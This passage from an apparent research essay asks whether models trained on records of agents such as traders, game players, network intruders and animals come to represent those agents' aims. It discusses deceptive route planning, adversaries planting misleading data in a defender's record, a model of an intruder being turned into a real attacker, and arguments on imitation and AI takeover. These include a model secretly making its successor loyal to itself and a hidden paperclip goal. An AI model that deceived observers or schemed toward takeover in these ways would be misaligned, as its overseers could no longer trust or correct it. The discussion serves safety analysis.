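Acero then fitted linear probes to estimate the proportions from the network's activations. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the probe for momentum traders scored 0.92. Probes fitted to 22 summary statistics of the orders scored 0.52, and those fitted to an untrained network's activations scored 0.42. For the market maker, the corresponding scores were 0.97, 0.92 and 0.81, so the trained network's advantage was small. The market maker's share is easy to see from the spread.

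This is the best evidence so far that a model of order flow represents the agents behind it. It resembles the weighted mixture of candidate agents, except that all the candidates are present at once and the model has to estimate how much each contributes. But an estimate that a third of the orders come from momentum traders doesn't specify what any one of them wants. Acero didn't test whether changing the internal estimate would change the model's orders. A good estimate of the mix also didn't guarantee realistic trading, since the typical spread in rollouts differed from the true one by 4.9 ticks (a tick is the smallest price step).

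A "typical trader" may not exist. If each simulated order is drawn from the average of everyone's behaviour, the proportions of different orders will be right, but no simulated trader will carry out a plan. Sampling moves from the average of several chess players has the same problem. Real order streams contain traces of individual plans. One buy order makes another more likely, probably in large part because institutions split their purchases into several orders. None of the five networks in Nigmatulin and colleagues' experiment matched both this persistence and AMD's actual price movements.

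To emulate one trader, a model needs records that keep that trader's orders together. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues had such records. They trained TradeFM on sequences from single participants and from whole markets, with an input that sets which kind the model produces. When they set it to a single participant, the sizes and timing of the orders varied less, as they expected. They didn't test whether a simulated participant would keep buying until it had the shares it needed, which would be better evidence of an aim.

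Most order-level models therefore emulate a crowd of traders. In one case of market manipulation, Li and colleagues found that the similarity between real and simulated spreads fell from 0.870 to 0.835 and then recovered to 0.873. The drop is small, but it fits with the model simulating the crowd's usual behavior while one real trader behaved unusually.

### A market need not have one set of preferences

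The crowd as a whole might not behave like a single agent, as a market with two buyers shows. One buys only apples and the other only pears, and each spends all their money.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Apple buyer's money | Pear buyer's money | Bought in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 40 apples, 20 pears |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 20 apples, 40 pears |

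Suppose a single consumer with 100 to spend made both choices. On Monday, Tuesday's fruit would have cost 20 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 80. The consumer could have bought it and had 20 left over, so they must prefer Monday's fruit. But on Tuesday, Monday's fruit would also have cost 80, so they must prefer Tuesday's. No consumer with fixed preferences who always wants more fruit could have made both choices, even though each of the two buyers is consistent.

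Economists often treat a whole group as a single consumer, called a representative agent. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argued that this is unjustified even when everyone in the group maximises their own utility, a number that is higher for outcomes a person prefers. He called the resulting conclusions "usually misleading and often wrong". In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv require a representative agent to have the same kind of preferences as the population, and show that one exists only under strong restrictions. For example, each person's utility must be linear in what they receive, so that a tenth apple adds as much utility as the first.

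In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth attributes a market's lack of a utility function to a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth. If both fruits cost 1, our two buyers would get 80 apples and 20 pears with Monday's division of money, but 20 apples and 80 pears with Tuesday's. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so the purchases depend on the market's history. Wentworth compares a market to a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee will add either topping to a plain pizza but won't swap one for the other, so it keeps whichever it has.

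A model fitted to a market as if it were one agent may fail when wealth moves between traders, even if prices return to familiar levels. The order record doesn't include traders' wealth, so a model would have to infer it from how they trade.

### Could a market be an optimiser anyway?

The opposing argument starts from how hard it is to take money out of a financial market. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth recalls combining this idea with coherence theorems. According to these theorems, a system that trades and can't be drained of money by a clever partner must be maximising expected utility. If both claims hold, a market has a utility function, and we only need to find it.

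The fruit market is a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument, because its choices are inconsistent but an outsider can't make money from them. The outsider could try to exchange Monday's fruit for Tuesday's and back again, charging a small fee each time. But the apple buyer would never give up 20 apples for pears, so the first exchange wouldn't happen.

A better version of the argument appears in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where Wentworth withdrew the claim that gaps in a system's preferences are harmless. The gaps lead to a dominated strategy, one that wastes something another strategy would have kept. This might happen if the two buyers don't know in advance whether they will face Monday's situation or Tuesday's, and both are equally likely. Without an agreement, each buyer gets either 40 or 20 pieces of fruit, an average of 30. If they instead agree that whoever's fruit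 is cheap will have 80 to spend and the other will have 20, each gets either 80 or 10 pieces, an average of 45.

The agreement also removes the contradiction. The market now buys 10 apples and 80 pears at Monday's prices, and 80 apples and 10 pears at Tuesday's. Each purchase would have cost 170 on the other day, so a single consumer could have made both choices. Traders who avoid this kind of waste therefore look more like one agent.

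How far real markets go in this direction depends on whether traders can make such agreements before they know who will gain. Options and insurance cover some risks, but nobody can insure against everything that might change their wealth. A cautious buyer might also refuse a deal that sometimes leaves them with only 10 pieces of fruit.

A market can look like one agent for a simpler reason, which is that wealth hasn't moved. If the apple buyer always has 80% of the money, the market buys exactly what one consumer would buy to maximise

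0.8 ln(apples) + 0.2 ln(pears).

On Tuesday, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. A rollout usually covers minutes or hours, when wealth probably shifts little, so fixed weights could reasonably approximate the market's aggregate preferences. But every trade needs a buyer and a seller, and a single agent has no reason to trade with itself, so this approximation leaves out most of what an order-level model has to predict.

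In real markets, a price can partly recover after a large purchase. Many traders, each looking for a profit, can produce this recovery without anyone aiming for it, even though it looks purposeful. The networks in Nigmatulin and colleagues' experiment failed to reproduce it.

### When programs trade, and the model joins in

Many of the recorded traders are programs. In their Chinese data, Li and colleagues found that the number of orders jumped nearly every ten minutes, which they attribute to traders who act at fixed intervals. A program that buys the same amount every minute is easier to emulate than a person acting on a rumour, because its past orders reveal most of its rule, though they may not show how much it has left to buy. All of Acero's traders were simple programs, so the success of the probes is better evidence about algorithmic traders than about people. If the recorded programs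 are neural networks, a model trained on their orders could also acquire their hidden traits, though the known theorem applies only when both networks started from the same weights.

However, firms can rewrite their programs overnight, and a frozen model would keep emulating the old ones. Training on many different markets might help. In an experiment with a simpler artificial market, Acero kept the amount of data fixed and varied how many different market settings it came from. The log loss on new markets fell from 3.57 with one setting to 1.34 with 256, about as low as with a new setting for every training sequence.

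When a model trades, its own orders also become part of its input. In the real record, heavy buying often coincides with good news that would have raised the price anyway. A predictor without access to the news will treat even inserted orders as a sign of it, much like the model that copied the stock trader, and this might help explain why the simulated prices move too far. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for M3. When they multiplied the buy orders in a rollout, the price rose quickly, possibly because the model continued as if the market were approaching its daily price limit. Longer memory alone wouldn't fix this, but training on orders placed at random times would help, because their timing would be unrelated to the news.

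Errors like these matter to anyone who trains a trading program inside a simulator. Li and colleagues trained one in MarS to buy a large number of shares within five minutes. The program started 6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) worse than their best simple schedule and ended 2 to 6 better. They measured this improvement in simulated prices, and Nigmatulin and colleagues warn that a simulator with the wrong reactions can reward strategies that would lose money in a real market.

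Once a model trades in the real market, its forecasts start to change what it is trying to predict. Suppose a share would rise by g in the next hour without the model, and its owner buys more when the forecast f is higher, which adds kf to the rise. The forecast is correct only if

f = g + kf, so f = g / (1 − k).

Say g is 0.2% and k is 0.5. A model trained before its owner began trading forecasts 0.2%, and the price rises 0.3%. After retraining on similar hours, it forecasts 0.3% and the price rises 0.35%. The forecast approaches 0.4%, where it is accurate but half of the rise comes from the model's own trades. If ten firms use the same model, each needs a k of only 0.05 to produce this result. (The example treats impact as proportional to the size of the order and ignores the later fall in price, so real feedback would be less tidy.)

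janus's argument that a predictor has no reason to steer the world doesn't cover this case, because the forecasts affect the data the model later trains on. Ordinary retraining still only fits a record that already exists, so it doesn't directly reward a forecast for moving the price. But if a firm runs several models and keeps whichever has been most accurate, it may end up selecting the one whose forecasts cause the trades that make them come true.

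## What is learned from adversaries who hide their aims?

An adversary such as an enemy commander, an intruder in a computer network or an opponent in a card game may choose an act because of what a watcher will conclude from it, whereas a wolf doesn't choose its route to confuse whoever reads the data from its collar. A record of an adversary who does this contains acts meant to mislead the people who want to learn from it.

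### A feint in numbers

Suppose an attacker aims at one of two towns, A or B, with equal chance, and a watcher sees which road it takes first. Attackers that aim at A take the road towards A with probability 0.8, and attackers that aim at B take it with probability 0.3. If the watcher sees the attacker on that road, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | road to A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

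If attackers instead take the road towards A half the time, whatever their aim, the 0.8 and the 0.3 both become 0.5. The answer is then 0.5, and the watcher learns nothing about their aim from the road they take.

Knowing the aim of the first kind of attacker would lower a predictor's average log loss on the choice of road from 0.69 to 0.56. With the second kind, the loss is 0.69 whether or not the predictor knows the aim, so training on those choices does nothing to make the model represent an aim. In the model's rollouts, these attackers choose either road with equal probability, which reproduces the feint perfectly.

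An observer who knows that an attacker usually sets off the wrong way can infer its goal as well as if it usually set off the right way. If we swap the 0.8 and the 0.3, seeing the attacker on the road to A raises the probability of B to 0.73. Researchers who study deceptive planning define deception by its effect on the observer. For two candidate goals, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) defines a step as deceptive if it leaves the observer thinking the real goal is no more probable than the other. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) uses the term "goal obfuscation" for acting so that the observations fit several goals.

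A longer record helps, because every route has a last deceptive point, after which the agent heads openly for its goal. But even a record that includes the final strike may not teach a model that the attacker had a target from the start. The model could pick a road at random and later pick a target at random, much as a chatbot playing twenty questions might not choose an object until the user gives up. If real attackers' roads and targets are unrelated, these separate random choices would match the record exactly.

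The record can distinguish an aim from two independent coin flips only if it includes at least two acts that nothing but the aim connects. Suppose a flood closes the road to B. Attackers that want B wait, while those that want A carry on. When the water recedes, the attackers that waited strike B. The two-coin model would predict that half of them strike A, so a model that predicts this record well has to keep track of something that works like an aim from the flood to the strike. Preparations can also provide this connection. If attackers bound for B pack boats and the record lists their baggage, the boats predict the target however the attackers march in between.

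### Imitating players who can't talk

The board game Diplomacy provides a large record of people who cooperate, bluff and betray each other. Seven players each control a European power. They write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them at the same time. They usually negotiate between turns. In the "No Press" version they can't exchange messages, so they signal through their orders, for example by supporting another power's attack to propose an alliance.

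Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network called DipNet on 156,468 Diplomacy games between people. DipNet received the state of the board and the orders from the last round of moves, in a form that showed who had helped or attacked whom. Given the player's real orders for the units it had already processed, it predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly, compared with 47.5% when it had to build on its own predictions. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time.

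When DipNet was not given the previous orders, its accuracy fell by only one point, to 60.3%. Its accuracy therefore came mostly from the board and very little from recent evidence about who was loyal to whom. That evidence mattered more for coordinating many units. For the sixteenth unit in a set, DipNet predicted 32.2% of support orders correctly with the previous orders and 25.9% without them.

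The record also left out much of what the players knew. In 105,266 of the games, players had exchanged messages that the dataset doesn't include, so the network had to predict the results of deals missing from its data. Players who can't exchange messages sometimes signal with orders that the rules make impossible. For instance, Russia might give an impossible order to suggest that France attack England. The researchers' software ruled out invalid orders, so these signals were lost too.

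DipNet played well by the standards of the time. One copy won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, the best earlier program, while one copy of Albert won 5.8% against six copies of DipNet. DipNet was less good at reproducing human cooperation. In No Press games between people, 14.7% of support orders helped another power, compared with 7.4% in games between copies of DipNet. Further training by reinforcement learning in games against itself raised that share to 9.1%, but the proportion of this help that made any difference to the result fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

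As in chess, pure imitators of strong players tend to be weaker than the players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried to fix this in Diplomacy by adding foresight. Their program looks one turn ahead at what all seven players might do and chooses a policy π that makes

u(π) − λ D_KL(π ‖ τ)

as large as possible. Here u(π) is the expected score, τ is a policy that imitates people, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. A very large λ gives back the imitator, and a λ of 0 ignores human habits except when drawing up the list of moves to consider.

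With λ at 0.1, the program predicted people's orders in 226 games about as accurately as the imitator did. Over 700 games against copies of the imitator, it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator would have. With λ at 0.001, it was less human-like but stronger. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, it took 32.9% of the points and the imitator took 7.9%, where an equal share is 14.3%. DORA and another program, both trained mainly by reinforcement learning, predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of people's orders, respectively. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA was superhuman in a two-player version but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

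Two models can therefore predict people equally well but differ greatly in how well they play to win. The accuracy figures also average over all orders, most of which probably have nothing to do with betrayal, so a network could score well without predicting a single betrayal.

### Newer models of opponents

In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team that the opponent discovers only as the battle goes on. Players bluff by revealing details that suggest one kind of team and then producing a surprise. The website where they play saves battles from a spectator's point of view. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, reconstructed both players' views of more than 475,000 battles. They used statistics on the teams people usually bring to fill in any part of a team that a player never revealed.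 This probably replaced unrevealed surprises with more common choices.

Transformers with up to 200 million parameters learned from the same record, some by pure imitation and others by reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to decisions that led to better results. Those trained by reinforcement learning played better. After further training that included millions of battles between programs, the best model ranked among the top 10% of active players.

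The models receive no description of the opponent's strategy and have to infer it from the battle so far. A failed experiment suggests what they infer. Grigsby and colleagues had one model play recent versions of itself, using realistic teams, and trained it further on the results. It became much better at beating itself but improved only inconsistently against people. From recordings of its games, the researchers concluded that it was playing as if each human opponent were its own earlier version. In the weighted mixture of candidate agents, the new data had put too much weight on that candidate. They got better results by using deliberately odd teams in the battles between programs, so that the model wouldn't associate an ordinary human team with those battles.

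Good play doesn't require an accurate picture of the opponent, though. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models on a wordless form of hide-and-seek. In each round both players choose one of two actions, and the seeker wins if the choices match. The opponents were programs whose beliefs the researchers could look up. Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on good moves raised its average score as seeker over 50 rounds from −13.5 to +2.3 against a program that models how other players learn. A version that also learned to write out its view of the opponent's strategy improved too. But when the researchers asked this version how likely the opponent thought the model was to choose a given action, its answers were less accurate than always saying 50%.

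The best move depends only on which of the opponent's actions is more likely, so a forecast of 51% leads to the same choice as one of 99%. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had trouble inferring beliefs. It chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 96.3% when given the true belief. Xie and colleagues also constructed opponents that would act the same way now but learn differently from the next round, so a single forecast can't identify an opponent's state. Their game is very simple, and they caution that its programs' beliefs have not been validated as a stand-in for human beliefs.

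### What models learn from battlefields and break-ins

The best-documented battlefield data come from Ukraine. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian defence companies train and check their algorithms. Another platform, Avengers Labs, holds images from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that developers use these images to train models that recognize and classify objects such as tanks and drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says the resulting systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies will be able to train models on the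 data without removing them from the platform.

A model trained to label tanks in pictures does not need to learn where a tank is going, let alone what its commander intends. The same cameras could in principle supply tracks of vehicles over time, and a model trained to continue those tracks would be much closer to an emulator. But the tracks would show only movement, some of which might be a feint.

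Other military projects do try to generate behaviour. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes training models on an enemy's doctrine, combining the result with current sightings, and using it in simulated war games. Doctrine describes how an army is supposed to fight, so a model trained on it would learn what the enemy's manuals recommend. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) summarizes a thesis in which models trained on 30 expert flights reproduced a demanding manoeuvre, even when some information about the situation was missing. This is behaviour cloning of a skilled pilot, who had no reason to mislead the people recording the flights. The models have not yet been compared with real flight data.

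Researchers have gone further with network intrusions, because computers log what happens on them. Most programs that use such logs try to detect or reconstruct attacks, but Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer what the intruder cared about. They took logs of six attacks that security testers had staged for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and turned each attack into a sequence of 7 to 55 actions. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour sensible, to assign weights to preferences such as causing serious harm, staying for a long time and erasing evidence.

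Two versions of the method ranked the preferences similarly for five of the six attacks. Shinde and Doshi relied on this agreement because, they note, an attacker's true preferences are usually unknown. But both versions assume the attacker is an expert, so their agreement can't test that assumption. In one attack the intruder left evidence behind, and one version gave erasing evidence a negative weight, as if the intruder preferred to leave it. The intruder could equally have been careless or short of time, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour can remove this ambiguity. Shinde and Doshi suggest using the learned preferences to simulate how the same attacker would behave on other computers, but leave this to future work.

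*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) comes closer to an emulator. It trains a program to defend a network, partly through practice in imagined rollouts. One component predicts the attacker's next action and target computer, using only what the defender has seen and done. When attackers set off a honeypot, a decoy computer meant to be attacked, "avoidant" ones withdraw and "enticed" ones continue. The component never receives these labels, but distinguishing the two types helps it predict the attacker's next move. It can learn to make these predictions because the testbed reveals the attacker's true actions during training, which a real intruder would not.

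None of these projects has published a comparison of behaviour generated from records of a real enemy with what that enemy did next. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may have run such tests in secret. Published work shows that models can recognize an enemy's equipment, describe past intrusions, and predict what attackers do in a testbed.

### From a model of an enemy to an enemy

To train a defender, a program has to turn the model's probabilities into actions by generating rollouts in which the model chooses what the attacker does, so the model is already serving as the attacker's policy. If somebody connects the same outputs to a real network or aircraft, the attacks become real, although the model hasn't changed.

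How much work this last step takes depends on the form of the output. The component in *FOE-Dreamer* names a type of action and a target, which somebody would still have to turn into working commands. A model that outputs the movements of an aircraft's controls needs much less translation.

*Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (Smid, van der Putten and Plaat, 2025) gives a harmless example of a model becoming an opponent. In its simplified version of a Nintendo strategy game, the computer's side learns from a player's demonstrations and then fights that player. The computer imitated players well in defence but not in attack. A model of a real enemy could be similarly uneven, and defenders who trained against it would then get good practice in only some situations.

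A model that emulates an intruder would also be prone to the auto-suggestive delusion, because the defender's logs may not show why the real intruder chose a target. The model would probably be a worse attacker than the original, but it could still do damage.

Developers may reward the simulated enemy for getting past the defences, to make it stronger. This gives defenders harder practice, but it also moves the model from emulation towards optimization, so its behaviour becomes weaker evidence about the real enemy. A penalty like the one Jacob and colleagues used could limit this shift.

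Relying too heavily on such a model is dangerous for the defender as well. *StratFormer* (2026), a transformer for games with hidden information, first learns to predict its opponents while playing a cautious strategy that doesn't depend on who they are, and then learns to exploit them. According to the paper, the strategy that best exploits a known opponent is itself easy to exploit if the model of that opponent is wrong. An adversary who knows that defenders train on its past behaviour therefore has a reason to make their model wrong.

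### Adversaries who know about the record

The simplest way for an adversary to spoil a record is to behave differently while being recorded. *LLMHoney* (2025), which uses a language model to make a honeypot more convincing, notes that a sophisticated attacker might check whether a system is a decoy. Attackers who discover that it is can leave or fake their behavior. Honeypot logs may therefore overrepresent careless intruders, and a model trained on them would emulate the attackers who pose the least threat.

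An adversary can also keep changing its behaviour as the observer learns. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, using grid maps with five possible destinations. They first trained an observer network on honest journeys. For each of 400 new journeys, the network predicted the agent's destination from roughly the first half, then trained on the whole journey and its true destination.

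An agent with a fixed style of deception did well at first because the observer had seen only honest travellers, but its routes soon became as easy to predict as those of the attacker that usually sets off the wrong way. Another agent adjusted its route after each journey, but the observer had always learned more by the time the agent used the new route. The most successful agent was trained to anticipate how the observer would learn. Throughout, the observer assigned a lower probability to this agent's true destination than to any other agent's, though its routes were slightly longer. When simulated pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agents, they caught this one least often, but they caught every kind of agent more often as the observer improved.

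A frozen model of an enemy is at a disadvantage compared with Cao and colleagues' observer, because it stops learning while the enemy continues to adapt. The observer also always learned the true destination afterwards, an advantage few defenders have. But the agent saw the observer's guesses, which a real adversary might not.

Planting misleading data can be more effective than hiding. Suppose a defender has a record of 100 attacks like those in the first example. About 55 began on the road to A, and 40 of these ended at A, which gives the same probability as before, 0.73. The adversary now makes 45 minor raids that take the road to A and strike A. The record now has 100 attacks that began on that road, 85 of which ended at A, so a model trained on it gives A a probability of 0.85. For the attack that matters, the adversary takes the road to A and turns off to B.

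Every entry in that record is true, so a check for forged or damaged data would find nothing wrong. Some adversaries also tamper with the record. Shinde and Doshi included erasing evidence among an adversary's possible preferences because intruders do it. A model trained on an edited log learns a version of events in which the erased acts never happened.

Defenders can give more weight to acts that take a lot of time or money to fake. An army can easily send a few raiders down a road, but it wastes time and money if it packs hundreds of boats it doesn't need. Defenders can also create their own version of the flood by closing a road and watching who waits. This works best against an adversary that doesn't expect it. Most earlier research on deceptive routes assumed that the observer can only watch, but *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025)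 plans routes for an agent that expects the observer to interfere.

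## If the recorded agents are not human, which grounds for optimism remain?

People who expect language models to turn out fairly safe usually give two kinds of reasons. Some are about the data. They argue that people wrote it, so it contains human values, and a program that imitates people should behave roughly as people do. Other reasons are about the training, such as the argument that a program that only predicts a fixed record gains nothing by influencing the world. Most of the reasons about data don't apply to a model trained on wolf tracks or an intruder's logs. A few of the reasons about training don't apply either, because they depend on how varied human writing is.

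### Human values in the data

Suppose an alien civilization trained a language model on its own writing. The model would learn the same chemistry as our models, because vinegar and baking soda react the same way everywhere. But it couldn't predict what a person would think of somebody who broke a promise to a dying friend. Models trained on human writing can often predict such judgements, and if a model's output controls something, its prediction of what a decent person would do can guide what happens.

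Copying people faithfully isn't enough to make a model do what its users want, because people have goals of their own and the copy would have them too. A more modest claim is that a model of people will have ordinary human faults and not much worse ones.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), accepts this claim despite being very pessimistic about AI. According to Byrnes, an AI system can do impressive things for one of two reasons. The first is that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. Byrnes calls this consequentialism and considers it ruthless by default, because such a program will use any means that work. If its designers try to teach it that lying is bad, it may learn only that getting caught is bad. The second is that the system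 imitates skilled people, in which case it isn't ruthless by default, because the people it imitates aren't.

The same reasoning gives a different answer when the recorded agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning, like most of the specialists that Gato learned from. If one of them had found a bug that gave it endless points, its log would be full of examples of it exploiting the bug, and an imitator would learn to do the same. Market records include manipulation, and an intruder's log consists largely of break-ins. An AI assistant's output is a borderline case because the assistant isn't human but learned from human writing, so a model trained on that output gets some human values second-hand.

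Byrnes also thinks that imitators can't get far beyond their data. In a discussion below the essay, Byrnes says a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe learns during that month. This limit would be reassuring, at least until somebody found a way around it. But it may not apply to records of AI systems in training, which contain the learning itself. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on such records, and it learned how to improve at a new task, though only in small artificial settings.

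### Is imitation still a safe target?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of people would very probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. A program that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from the people it imitates, so they think anyone predicting such a disaster needs a very careful argument.

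Part of this reasoning works for any record that doesn't contain the feared behaviour. No wolf has taken over the world, so a faithful emulation of a wolf wouldn't either, even though wolves presumably have no view on human extinction. But the argument rules out only what the recorded agents wouldn't do, so a model of an intruder might still break in. It also gives little reassurance about a model of AI systems more capable than any person, since nobody has a long record of what such systems do with power.

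The argument assumes that the imitation is good, and the log loss is a poor guide to rare acts. Suppose the recorded agents never do some disastrous thing, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million at every step. This adds only

−ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.000001

to the average loss, so training would barely correct it. Over a hundred million steps, the model would do the disastrous thing about a hundred times. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the alignment researcher Owain Evans makes a similar point about chatbots: if a billion people use one every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of badly misaligned behaviour could do a lot of harm.

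Taking over the world would require a long series of such acts. These acts would not be independent, because a predictor uses its own earlier output as evidence about who is acting, so the chance of ten in a row is higher than the 10⁻⁶⁰ that independence would imply. A language model that has produced one villainous act may continue as a villain, since fiction contains many villains. A model trained on the tracks of a few wolves is safer in this respect, because its data contain no villains to imitate.

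Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that strong imitators would be dangerous, and several of their answers rely on human limitations. David Krueger had suggested that "achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". A learner might therefore settle on the simpler idea and pursue X by the most effective means, such as seizing control of everything first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to fit all its data, and that no person has ever planned that way. They argue that a theory in which people act optimally in a few special contexts, but like ordinary people otherwise, would be needlessly complicated. They add that no one could collect a dataset of only optimal human actions, because people can't reliably recognize them.

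For game-playing programs, that answer is much weaker. Anyone can collect a million games by one strong engine, and computers have worked out perfect play for chess endings with few pieces. On a record of perfect play, "play like this program" and "play the best move" predict the same moves, so the log loss can't favour emulation over optimization. This matters little in chess, where even the best play consists only of chess moves. It could matter more for a program that heats buildings, because a learner that had adopted the goal "keep costs down" might find ways to cut costs that the recorded program never used.

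Another argument comes from a short story by Gwern Branwen. In the story, an imitator infers that its recent output is part of the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues that story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out. A model that predicts the author's words would therefore produce only the sort of plan a novelist invents. This reply no longer holds if the likely author is a highly capable AI system, which is why Hubinger and colleagues worried about asking a predictor for research from the future.

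Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI, argued that a program able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Some people fear that this ability could then serve ends of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer partly that human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy, and nothing like a search that would use every resource in reach. This is less true of a chess engine's planning. They also argue that a planning routine only returns a plan, which doesn't depend on the agent being human. The plan might list the emails and payments needed to have some computers built, but nobody builds the computers unless something sends the emails. When a rollout controls real equipment, its actions do take effect, but they are the emulated agent's actions, and there is still no reason to expect the planning routine to have a separate plan.

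### Can we understand the characters, or give them better role models?

One advantage of human-like characters is that we already know a lot about people. Marks and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These are strange things for a program to write, but they are easy to explain if it is playing a character based on people. Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also expect a model to represent a deceptive assistant much as it represents the deceptive people in its data, which would help researchers detect the deception.

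Models can learn non-human characters even from human writing. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example of a misaligned AI's goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training as an assistant would have encouraged it.

We can't use our knowledge of people to decide what to look for in a wolf or a trading program. The probes described in earlier sections found a chess player's strength, a fly's sex and the share of momentum traders in a market without needing the agent to resemble a person. But researchers had to know what they wanted to measure and have the right answers for some cases. We don't have those answers for resentment in wolves, because nobody knows what it would look like in a wolf's track or whether wolves feel it at all.

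People can also change a language model's characters by adding text to its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the training data's descriptions of AI. They then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

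The researchers used other language models to write nearly 15 million documents about AI systems in similar situations, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one version the AI systems behaved well, and in another they behaved badly. Each version made up about 1% of the training data for one model. To check whether the effect would generalize, the researchers wrote no documents for 1,503 of the questions. The table shows how often each model, prompted to act as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned action.

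| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the good examples lasted through further training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Less predictably, the model that had seen the bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary model after the same further training.

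This is strong evidence that documents about AI affect how a model answers as an AI, but weaker evidence about how it would act, because the test was multiple choice. With two options, random answers would be misaligned half the time, so a model with hardly any preference could get a misalignment score of 45%. The documents may have mostly created a preference for good conduct rather than corrected a preference for bad conduct.

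The method depends on the model's ability to apply a description to its own behaviour. Language models can do this surprisingly well. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

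A model trained only on positions or chess moves can't learn good conduct from a written description. Its developers have to add recordings of the behaviour they want, such as tracks of wolves that kept away from sheep, or write a program to demonstrate it, as Kwon and colleagues did for tasks with safety limits. But records of animals also contain no discussion of AI, so a model trained on them can't pick up stories about an AI that turned against its makers. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped Tice and colleagues' models.

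### What survives in the training objective?

janus's argument that a predictor has no incentive to steer the world doesn't mention people, so it applies to wolf tracks as much as to novels. It stops holding once a model's output affects its later training data. A wolf's track from before anyone used such models may therefore fit the argument better than recent web pages, many of which contain text written by chatbots.

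The claim that a predictor isn't tied to any one aim depends more on the data. Human writing has millions of authors with conflicting aims, so a model that always wrote in pursuit of one aim would predict badly. A model trained only on a single chess engine's games has learned to emulate only agents that are trying to win. janus's thesis still holds, because the same training on different data could have produced a model that plays to lose, but changing the prompt can't make this model do so.

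Conditioning also works less well without varied data. To get careful advice, a user can ask a language model to emulate a cautious surgeon, or even a combination nobody recorded, such as a cautious surgeon who is also a pirate. The Maia chess models accept only a rating and some recent positions, and the virtual flies continue whatever movements they start with. A model trained on wolves can emulate one that ignores sheep only if some of the recorded wolves ignored sheep and something in the input distinguishes them from the others.

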